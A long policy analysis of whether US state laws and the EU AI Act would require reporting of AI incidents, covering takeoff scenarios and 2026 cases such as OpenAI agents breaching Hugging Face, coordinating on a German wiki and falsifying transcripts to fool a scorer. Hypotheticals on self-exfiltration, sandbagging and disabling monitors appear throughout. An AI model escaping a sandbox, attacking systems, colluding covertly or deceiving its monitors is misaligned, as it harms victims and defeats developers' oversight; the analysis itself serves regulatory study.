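Under the draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if the effect is indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient is harmed. Under the state laws, an error like that would not be a critical safety incident, even if the patient died, unless it also involved a theft of weights, a loss of control or another listed event.

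The draft also narrows other terms. The text of the act doesn't require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious, but the draft would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. The reason it gives is that a wider reading could produce a flow of reports that the authorities did not need to act on. Disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible, for example because an operator must rebuild physical equipment or cannot restore essential records. A six-hour city blackout caused by a model would not meet that part of the definition if the grid recovered fully, though any deaths during the blackout could make the event reportable.

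The draft defines a malfunction as a failure of the system to perform as intended or as its provider has documented. Many takeoff events would involve no malfunction, because a model that does its developer's research faster than expected has not failed. Even if officials treated an unexpected leap in performance as an "incident", it would count as serious only if it led to one of the listed harms.

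The definition in Article 3(49) also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates AI *models*. A system is roughly a model plus the software that makes it usable. An agent working on a company's computers is probably a system, but a file of weights in storage probably isn't, so the theft of that file is harder to fit into the definition.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists a reportable event that Article 3(49) doesn't mention, a "serious cybersecurity breach". Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, which the Code defines as access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether by the model or by an unauthorised actor. The Code doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so on its face a signatory would have to report the theft of its weights within five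 days even if the thief never used them.

Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definition prevails for any term defined in Article 3 of the act, including "serious incident". A company could therefore argue that the Code sets deadlines only for events that meet the act's definition, so a theft of weights is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). This argument has some support. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, and such a tool would not normally add to the law's duties.

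The wider reading still seems better. The commitment applies when the involvement of a signatory's model led to a serious breach, and the Code lists exfiltration without mentioning any other harm. Signatories are also meant to interpret the Code's measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours reporting a stolen model. A company loses little by reporting, since signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The theft might also meet the act's definition, if losing a secret worth billions counts as serious harm to property.

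The Code doesn't require a separate incident report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a serious incident occurs later, the company should include any pattern of related near misses in its reports on that incident.

A company can also be required to update its Model Report, the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, after a near miss or after a material change in the model's capabilities or use that undermines that explanation. The Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the update, only "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds for it. The company then has five business days after approving the update to give the AI Office access.

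### Eight events from a hypothetical takeoff

The table below applies these definitions to eight invented events. In each one, the model is large enough for every law to apply, any harm occurs where those laws apply, and nobody is injured or killed unless the description mentions it. The table also assumes that the EU duty covers the model, although lawyers dispute whether it covers unreleased models. "Arguable" means the answer depends on a fact the description leaves open or on a phrase that lawyers could reasonably read either way.

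| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores far higher than expected on tests of dangerous abilities | Not reportable: no harm and no deception | Not reportable: no harm | Not reportable as an incident; may require a Model Report update |
| AI takes over most of a company's AI research | Not reportable: no harm and no deception | Not reportable: no harm | Not reportable as an incident; may require a Model Report update |
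| Hackers steal the weights, and nobody is injured | Not reportable: the theft has to result in death or injury | Arguable: depends on whether the theft is serious harm to property and an incident of an "AI system" | Arguable, probably reportable: the Code lists weight theft, but the act's definition prevails |
| A model copies itself to computers outside the company | Arguable: only if it deceived the developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable: depends on whether the copying is serious harm to property | Arguable, probably reportable: the Code lists self-exfiltration, but the act's definition prevails |
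| A model hides an ability during a safety test | Arguable: depends on the purpose of the test and on the increase in risk | Not reportable: no harm | Not reportable as an incident; may require a Model Report update |
| A model disables a monitor | Arguable: depends on whether it did so deceptively and on the increase in risk | Not reportable: no harm | Arguable: only if this is a serious cybersecurity breach |
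| An escaped model wrecks another firm's servers, causing $20 million in damage | Arguable: the damage is far below $1 billion, but deception during the escape might count | Reportable: serious harm to property | Reportable: serious harm to property, and a cyberattack |
| An escaped model causes three deaths | Reportable: loss of control causing death | Reportable: death of a person | Reportable: death of a person |

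Only the deaths are clearly reportable in the three states. Every "arguable" entry in their column depends on the deception clause, and so on the developer's own judgement of what its model intended and how much the risk has grown.

Under the state laws, whether the escape that wrecks the servers must be reported can depend on a physical injury. If a technician cut his hand while trying to shut the model out, and the loss of control caused the cut, the event would be clearly reportable. Without the cut, $20 million in damage would not be enough, and neither would $999 million, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

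Deaths don't always make an event reportable in the states either. If a person asked a chatbot how to poison a family, followed its advice and killed three people, the developer would have no duty to report the deaths as a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the weights, the model stayed under its developer's control, and three deaths fall far short of 50. Under the EU definition, the deaths would probably count as an indirect result of an incident involving the system, because the Commission's draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and a developer can foresee that some users will ask about poisons.

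Whether a company must report that a model hid an ability depends on what the company was testing. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs worse on purpose, perhaps because it recognises a test and expects its developer to restrict it if it does well. If the company built the test to detect sandbagging, the exemption for evaluations applies. If it built the test to measure knowledge of biological weapons, the exemption probably doesn't apply, and the company has to decide whether a safety test is part of its "controls or monitoring". It probably is if the company uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

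The company can report sandbagging only if it detects it. If the sandbagging succeeds, the test result looks like an ordinary low score, and the company learns nothing that could start a reporting period. The Code's glossary lists sandbagging as an example of "deception", but the definition is for assessing risk and does not make sandbagging a reportable event.

Under the state laws, the deception clause may cover a model that switches off a monitor only if the model hides what it did. This distinction has some logic, since a developer can respond quickly to something it can see, but an agent that acts openly could still do a lot of damage in the hours before anyone notices that the monitor is off.

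### A warning about capabilities, without a capability trigger

The first two events in the table most directly indicate a takeoff, but none of the laws makes either a reportable incident. In finding (m) of SB 53, the California Legislature justified timely reports as a help to the government "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But all four kinds of critical safety incident concern something that has already happened through a model's actions, a theft or a developer's loss of control, rather than what a model is able to do.

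Suppose that in March a company's model can only help a trained biologist with routine steps in making a dangerous virus, and that in June a new version can guide a beginner through the whole process. The company discovers this in its own tests. An advanced capability that may threaten the public has emerged, as in finding (m). But the company has no critical safety incident to report, because nobody has been hurt and the model concealed nothing. The clause on catastrophic harm would apply only after someone used the model's help and, on the narrower reading, only after more than 50 people died or were seriously injured.

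The act's finding (i) fits the triggers better. It describes incident reporting as a way of monitoring the effects of AI after deployment, and a list of deaths, injuries and large losses can roughly do that.

The Legislature may have expected other parts of SB 53 to deal with capabilities. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and must periodically send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use. So the act does give officials some information about capabilities. But finding (m) is specifically about reporting critical safety incidents, and that duty, with its 15-day limit, is the part of the act that could inform officials quickly.

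Legislative findings don't create duties, but they can influence how a court reads an ambiguous one. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That could lead a court to require reporting in some arguable cases, such as when a model hides a dangerous ability in a test designed for something else. It couldn't make a high test score a critical safety incident, because none of the four definitions can be read that broadly.

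It is more practical to require reports of harm than of capabilities. A death is usually easy to recognise, but whether a model has a capability depends on how someone measures it. Test scores also rise with almost every new model, so a law that required a report of every improvement would make the few that mattered hard to find. Companies already set their own capability thresholds, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they define and assess those thresholds. But the act doesn't require a company to file an incident report when a model crosses one.

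California's annual review of SB 53 might not close the gap. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this list does not include "critical safety incident". The offices in New York and Illinois have more freedom, since their annual reports must include any updates to the law that they recommend.

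The definition of a frontier model could also matter more during a takeoff. A software intelligence explosion would steadily reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations could then be more capable than today's best models and still fall outside the state laws. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to, even when the incidents involve deaths.

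The European Commission's Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's ability to automate AI research and development and its ability to improve or replicate itself. Signatories must consider these abilities when they assess a model, but a model gaining one of them is not a serious incident.

If officials don't learn of such a change from incident reports, they have to notice it some other way. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, because its few staff were busy with urgent deadlines. In the same statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they urged the AI Office to set up a unit to do this.

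## What must developers report about models they have not released?

Developers of the largest models must give governments some information even when nothing has gone wrong. In California and New York, large developers must regularly summarise the risks of their internal use of AI. In the European Union, they must notify the Commission when a model passes a size threshold, and signatories of the Code of Practice must also submit a report by the time they put the model on the market. These duties are the most likely to apply at the start of a takeoff, which would begin with models that only the company's own staff can use. None of them requires a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI systems.

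### California's summaries

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

The word "any" limits this duty to assessments that the company has made. The duty to make them comes indirectly, from the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also cover the company's review of a model before using it extensively in-house (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the act doesn't define "extensively", and the company writes the framework itself. If the framework required only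 one assessment of internal use a year, the company could have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

The act also doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. Suppose AI agents ran 20% of a company's experiments in April and 70% in June. The company could submit, as its summary, a statement that it had assessed its internal use under its framework and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those the company made reasonably and in good faith. The company would have to report the increase only if it thought the increase was relevant to a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and even then a short summary might leave it out.

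Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that Cal OES could solve this problem by giving companies detailed requirements for their assessments. They believe SB 53 already gives it the power to do so, but the text offers little support for that. The act requires Cal OES to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries, and expressly lets it adopt regulations only to designate federal reporting standards. Cal OES could still ask specific questions on its submission form, though a company might refuse to answer any that went beyond the act. A state report has since recommended transparency into automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the recommendation is not law.

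A company that wants to send summaries on a schedule other than every three months has to tell Cal OES in writing, but it doesn't need approval. The schedule must be "reasonable", and only the Attorney General could challenge it in court. The provision also mentions "written updates, as appropriate". Grammatically, this fits updates to the schedule better, so a company could probably wait until the next summary to report an important change. However, an official could read the phrase as a duty to report such changes between summaries.

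A company with little revenue can also be exempt, because only large developers must send summaries. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would not have to provide a summary or a framework, however capable those models became. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the act doesn't say that it must review the summaries.

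### How late a New York summary can arrive

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duty, but a large developer that wants a different schedule must get the agreement of the office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the law. New York's framework requirement is also slightly stricter, because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

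The act itself doesn't say how soon after a quarter ends the summary must arrive. The department's current guidance sets the limit at 30 days, according to the National Law Review. A change on the first day of a quarter can therefore stay out of the state's view for about 120 days:

| Quarter | Change inside the company | Summary due | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | 1 January | 30 April | 119 days |
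| April to June 2027 | 1 April | 30 July | 120 days |
| July to September 2027 | 1 July | 30 October | 121 days |
| October to December 2027 | 1 October | 30 January 2028 | 121 days |

A change on the last day of a quarter would reach the state within 30 days, so the delay depends heavily on when in the quarter the change happens. If changes were spread evenly over the year and every company filed on the last permitted day, the average delay would be about 75 days.

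The table assumes that the company assesses the change in the quarter it happens. If a model took over much of a company's research on 1 July and the company next assessed its internal use in October, the summary would be due on 30 January, 213 days after the change. Neither state's act sets a deadline for assessing a change in how a company uses its models.

California's default schedule can be faster, because the act allows three months between summaries and adds no time for filing. If a company sent a summary on 1 July and finished a new assessment on 2 July, Cal OES would receive the next summary by about 1 October, 91 days after the assessment. But a company could roughly double that delay by choosing to report every six months, provided the schedule was reasonable.

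These are the delays when a company files on time. In either state, a large developer that fails to send a required summary faces the same maximum penalties as one that fails to report an incident.

### Transparency reports and the meaning of "deploy"

The public learns about a frontier model mainly from its transparency report. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish one by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can meet these requirements in its system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

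SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. A company's own employees are not third parties, so a model can do the company's research for a year without one. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either. New York uses the same definition.

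Suppose a company has a new model. Giving it to staff to write most of their code is not deployment, and neither is sending it to an outside laboratory that tests it for dangerous knowledge of biology. Letting twelve banks use it to find weaknesses in their software is deployment, even though the public can't use the model. Lending it to a university group that uses it to design better AI chips is probably deployment, because the group is using the model rather than developing or evaluating it, but the company might argue that better chips help to develop the model.

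The exemption for evaluation is reasonable, because if every outside test counted as deployment, a company would have to publish its risk assessment before outsiders could contribute to it. In a takeoff, though, the exemption would let a company bring in outside experts, learn from them that its model has a dangerous ability, and keep using the model internally without publishing anything.

A transparency report can also be out of date on the day it appears. The act doesn't require the company to disclose when it began using the model internally or whether it already has a better one. If a company began using a model in January, trained its successor by May, and released the first model in June, the June report could be accurate without mentioning the successor. A company that stopped releasing its best models would never have to publish a transparency report on them.

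Amendments to the California bill removed a requirement to disclose assessments of internal models to the public, leaving the confidential summaries for Cal OES.

### The EU's notification, Model Report and information requests

The AI Act requires earlier notice than any of the other laws. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so a developer can know before training ends that a model will cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The notification could reach the Commission months before the model is finished.

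The notification would contain little about what the model can do, since the test is based on the amount of computation. A company can also argue in it that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's life, so a long series of improvements to one large model might need only one notification.

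The Act is less clear about whether the duty covers a model that the company never intends to release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the obligations should not apply to a developer's own model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

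A company would rely on the definition, and the Commission on that last sentence. The definition has more legal weight, because a recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it. The Commission's best reply is that Article 52 expressly allows notification before a model has finished training, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. That reply works well for a model the company plans to sell, but less well for one it plans to keep to itself.

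Signatories of the Code of Practice do not have to give the AI Office access to a Model Report until they place the model on the market, and in some cases they get a short extension. The report covers a model's risks in far more detail than a state summary is likely to contain. The Code also expects signatories to assess risks during development, so a large part of the analysis may exist months earlier, but the AI Office has no automatic right to it during that time.

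Under Article 91, however, the Commission may request documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. It has to state the purpose of the request and set a time for the answer, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading information. The Commission could ask a developer how many of its experiments AI agents now run, if it could link the question to compliance. But somebody at the AI Office would have to suspect that something had changed, and the company might answer that a purely internal model falls outside the Act.

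### What employees may report

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who disclose dangers, or to use contracts to silence them. These employees can report a dangerous change inside the company without waiting for the next quarterly summary. This is the only route in the act by which a warning about an unreleased model could lawfully reach the state on the day somebody notices a problem.

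The act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

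LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds that employees outside this group also have some protection. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, which now includes violations of SB 53. Being in the group therefore matters mostly when the company has broken no rule.

Suppose an engineer on a training team learns that nobody has checked the work of the company's AI agents for a month. If the company's published framework promises regular human checks, the company has probably violated the act, and any employee may report it. If the framework doesn't promise them, the engineer must show that she is a covered employee and that the unchecked agents pose a specific danger of catastrophe, and she may fail to show either. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to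 AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read "covered employee" narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. A vague framework therefore weakens employee reports as a source of information, as well as the quarterly summary.

Outside evaluators have no such protection. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut it from the bill at the last minute, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop an evaluator from taking its concerns to the company's board or a regulator. This is a serious gap for unreleased models, because an evaluator may be the only outsider who has used one. Winshell (2025) likewise reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, but LawAI reads the law as excluding contractors too. It thinks some who work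 full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors could therefore learn of a problem before the state does. However, LawAI warns that companies could probably identify who wrote an anonymous report, and that the act doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

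An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit could cost the company more, but it would take far longer than three months.

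New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower protections partly fill the gap. LawAI describes them as broader than California's and notes that they cover a risk of significant harm to even one person.

### Whether anyone has filed a summary

Cal OES has opened a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains how to use the portal but gives no figures on filings. There is no public confirmation that a company has filed a summary or that officials have acted on one. However, the summaries are confidential, so a company could have met every deadline without any public sign of it.

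Under the law, some summaries should probably exist. LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer on 26 January 2026, based on public information about companies' training runs and revenue. On the default schedule, a company covered since 1 January would have had to submit three summaries by early October. It might have had to submit fewer if it had chosen a longer schedule or made fewer assessments.

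Officials' ability to use the summaries depends on their expertise. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the state report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, and the organisation helps whistleblowers, so the result is weak evidence about laboratory staff in general.

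California shows some signs of building this expertise. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office announced it was hiring an AI expert. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists one of its co-writers, Michael Chen, as now working at Cal OES. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, the report still treated how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident information as design choices for California.

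The annual report from Cal OES may not answer this question, because it must cover incidents but need not cover the summaries. The Attorney General must separately publish anonymised information about employees' reports. New York's office has more discretion, because its annual report must include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

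## How long did it take governments to learn of the 2026 incidents?

Only two of the 2026 incidents have at least approximate dates for both when the developer discovered the incident and when it notified a government. Both involved OpenAI's agents. The European Commission learned of the agents' breach of Hugging Face within ten days of the start of the attack. The Australian government learned of an agent's access to a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. In both cases, OpenAI took longer to find out what its agents had done than it then took to tell a government.

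### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

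The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 16:07 that day they were running commands on its servers. Hugging Face's security team contained the attack without OpenAI's help. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had finished.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It concerned agents in the same kind of test that were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, which, according to the technical report, did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating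 the same incident.

Detection therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, and OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. If its agents had left its internal systems alone on 19 July, the company might have had no reason to suspect its own test. It would probably have found out eventually, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. According to the technical report, there were three main signs:

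- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the hacking test. The on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, and tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

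These signs came 55, 23 and 15 days before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. The breach had not yet happened when they appeared, but OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. The incident response leaders did not realize at the time how significant the contact between the agents was.

Better monitoring might have shortened the lag. OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its public products on transcripts from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had deliberately left such safeguards off because the test measured what the models could do without them. It could have kept a monitor that only raised alerts, which would have interfered much less with the measurement.

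Even a same-day response was slower than the agents. At 14:43 on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, the agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work involving that family of internal models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

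Authorities first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the breach to law enforcement. Police therefore had a report four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them of their incidents before making them public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. OpenAI learned that it was responsible on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission on one of those two days.

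It is less clear when OpenAI notified US authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article gives no dates.

### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a little-used German website for software developers, as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

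OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, 117 days after it began. None of the monitoring in place had caught it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company said anything. By 7 September the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI, but Regnier declined to say when it had arrived. The gap between discovery and notice could have been a day or more than a month.

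The wiki incident probably took longer to detect than the Hugging Face breach, even though the agents left thousands of messages on a public website, because it had no victim with a security team watching for intruders.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government.

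Ten days is already longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow from January 2027. If OpenAI knew before 26 August, it also took longer than the 15 days California allows. This compares only the length of the delay, because those laws require reports to state officials and cover a short list of events. None of the laws compared in this report would have required OpenAI to report this kind of portal visit to the Australian government.

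### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after that first incident. Anthropic told the Commission before it told the public, but the officials who confirmed this did not say how long before.

Google's Gemini incidents happened in May, and Google confirmed them in September, between 93 and 152 days later. Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

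The US government received the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October as soon as the test model submitted them, but it may not have known that an AI model was the applicant. A State Department official would have needed some way to tell them apart from ordinary applications. Similarly, the government's records may have included the visit to the Medicare portal for weeks before OpenAI explained what it was.

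### The dates side by side

Detection lag starts on the first day of each event. Notification delay runs from the developer's discovery to its first notice to a government. The last column gives the longest time a government could have gone without knowing. Where the date of notice is missing, that time is measured to the publication date, because officials can read the news. A dash marks a missing date or a delay that cannot be calculated because a date is missing.

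| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Publication | Detection lag | Notification delay | Upper limit before a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU, 20 or 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | At most 1 day | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Weeks before 5 September | EU, by 7 September | 5 September | — | — | 117 days |
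| OpenAI agent accesses a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australia, 10 September | — | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | 84 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | — | EU, by 30 July | 30 July | — | — | 120 days |
| Google's Gemini incidents | May | — | — | September | — | — | 152 days |
| Meta models hack outside systems | — | — | — | By 26 August | — | — | — |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | — | — | — | October | — | — | — |

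Four of the five upper limits are nearly three months or more, and the exception is the breach that its victim detected and announced. The real delays may be much shorter than these limits. For example, Anthropic might have told the Commission about its incidents weeks before 30 July, and Google might have told a government in June.

The discovery dates also come from the developers. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on a scope that covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week, and left out how OpenAI had investigated the incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, pointed out that these dates excluded the earlier irregular activity in May. Nobody outside the company has publicly checked OpenAI's account of who knew what in the weeks before the attack.

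### Whether California's law required a report

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

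SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, which is narrower than KQED's explanation that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, and nobody has suggested that the company wanted its agents to deceive it or attack another firm.

Another of KQED's examples fits the exclusion better. In an April test, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed-off computer environment and get in touch once it was out. The model succeeded and then did more than the researcher had asked. If it had used deception to escape, Anthropic could fairly have said the test was designed to elicit that, though the exclusion would fit the additional steps less well.

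Arnold and Llerena take the deception clause element by element. They dismiss the other three kinds of critical safety incident because each requires actual harm, such as an injury, that the breach did not cause. In July they found each element of the remaining clause uncertain:

- The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it.
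- The breach arguably took place outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, because the test did not provide for an attack on a real company.
- The breach may not have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. It caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is a long way from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

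Evidence on the first element arrived on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's statement. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents wanted to stop an automated scorer from noticing that they cheated.

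This makes deception easier to establish than it was in July. Whether the agents deceived the *developer* is still debatable. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer and never mentioned fooling people. OpenAI could say that a scorer marks answers and is not one of its "controls or monitoring". An official could reply that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, which is a kind of monitoring. The official could add that the company relies on the results. The official seems to have the stronger argument, since a law against deceiving a developer would achieve little if it didn't cover deceiving the developer's automated systems.

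The third element remains the weakest. OpenAI's technical report might help an official here, because it describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation and calls their abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape". However, greater hacking ability does not necessarily raise the risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in AI models raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, so if that were enough, nearly every improvement would count. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the evidence against it is stronger than it was when he spoke.

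California learned of the breach quickly even though SB 53 did not apply. If the law had applied and its 15-day deadline had run from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A mandatory report would have mattered more for the German wiki incident, because OpenAI's leaders waited weeks before saying anything about it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

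State officials have other ways to investigate, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an inquiry into the hack. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records, with little success. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it.

### The EU dispute over unreleased models

OpenAI's notice to the Commission does not show whether EU law required it, because a company may also notify an authority so that the authority hears the news from the company first. The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had "voluntarily disclosed" to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

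Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The clearest basis for such a distinction is that the breach involved both a released and an unreleased model. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said that an internal research prototype, which it never intended to release, was mainly responsible for the breach. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, also took part, running code on Hugging Face's servers and reading protected data, according to the technical report.

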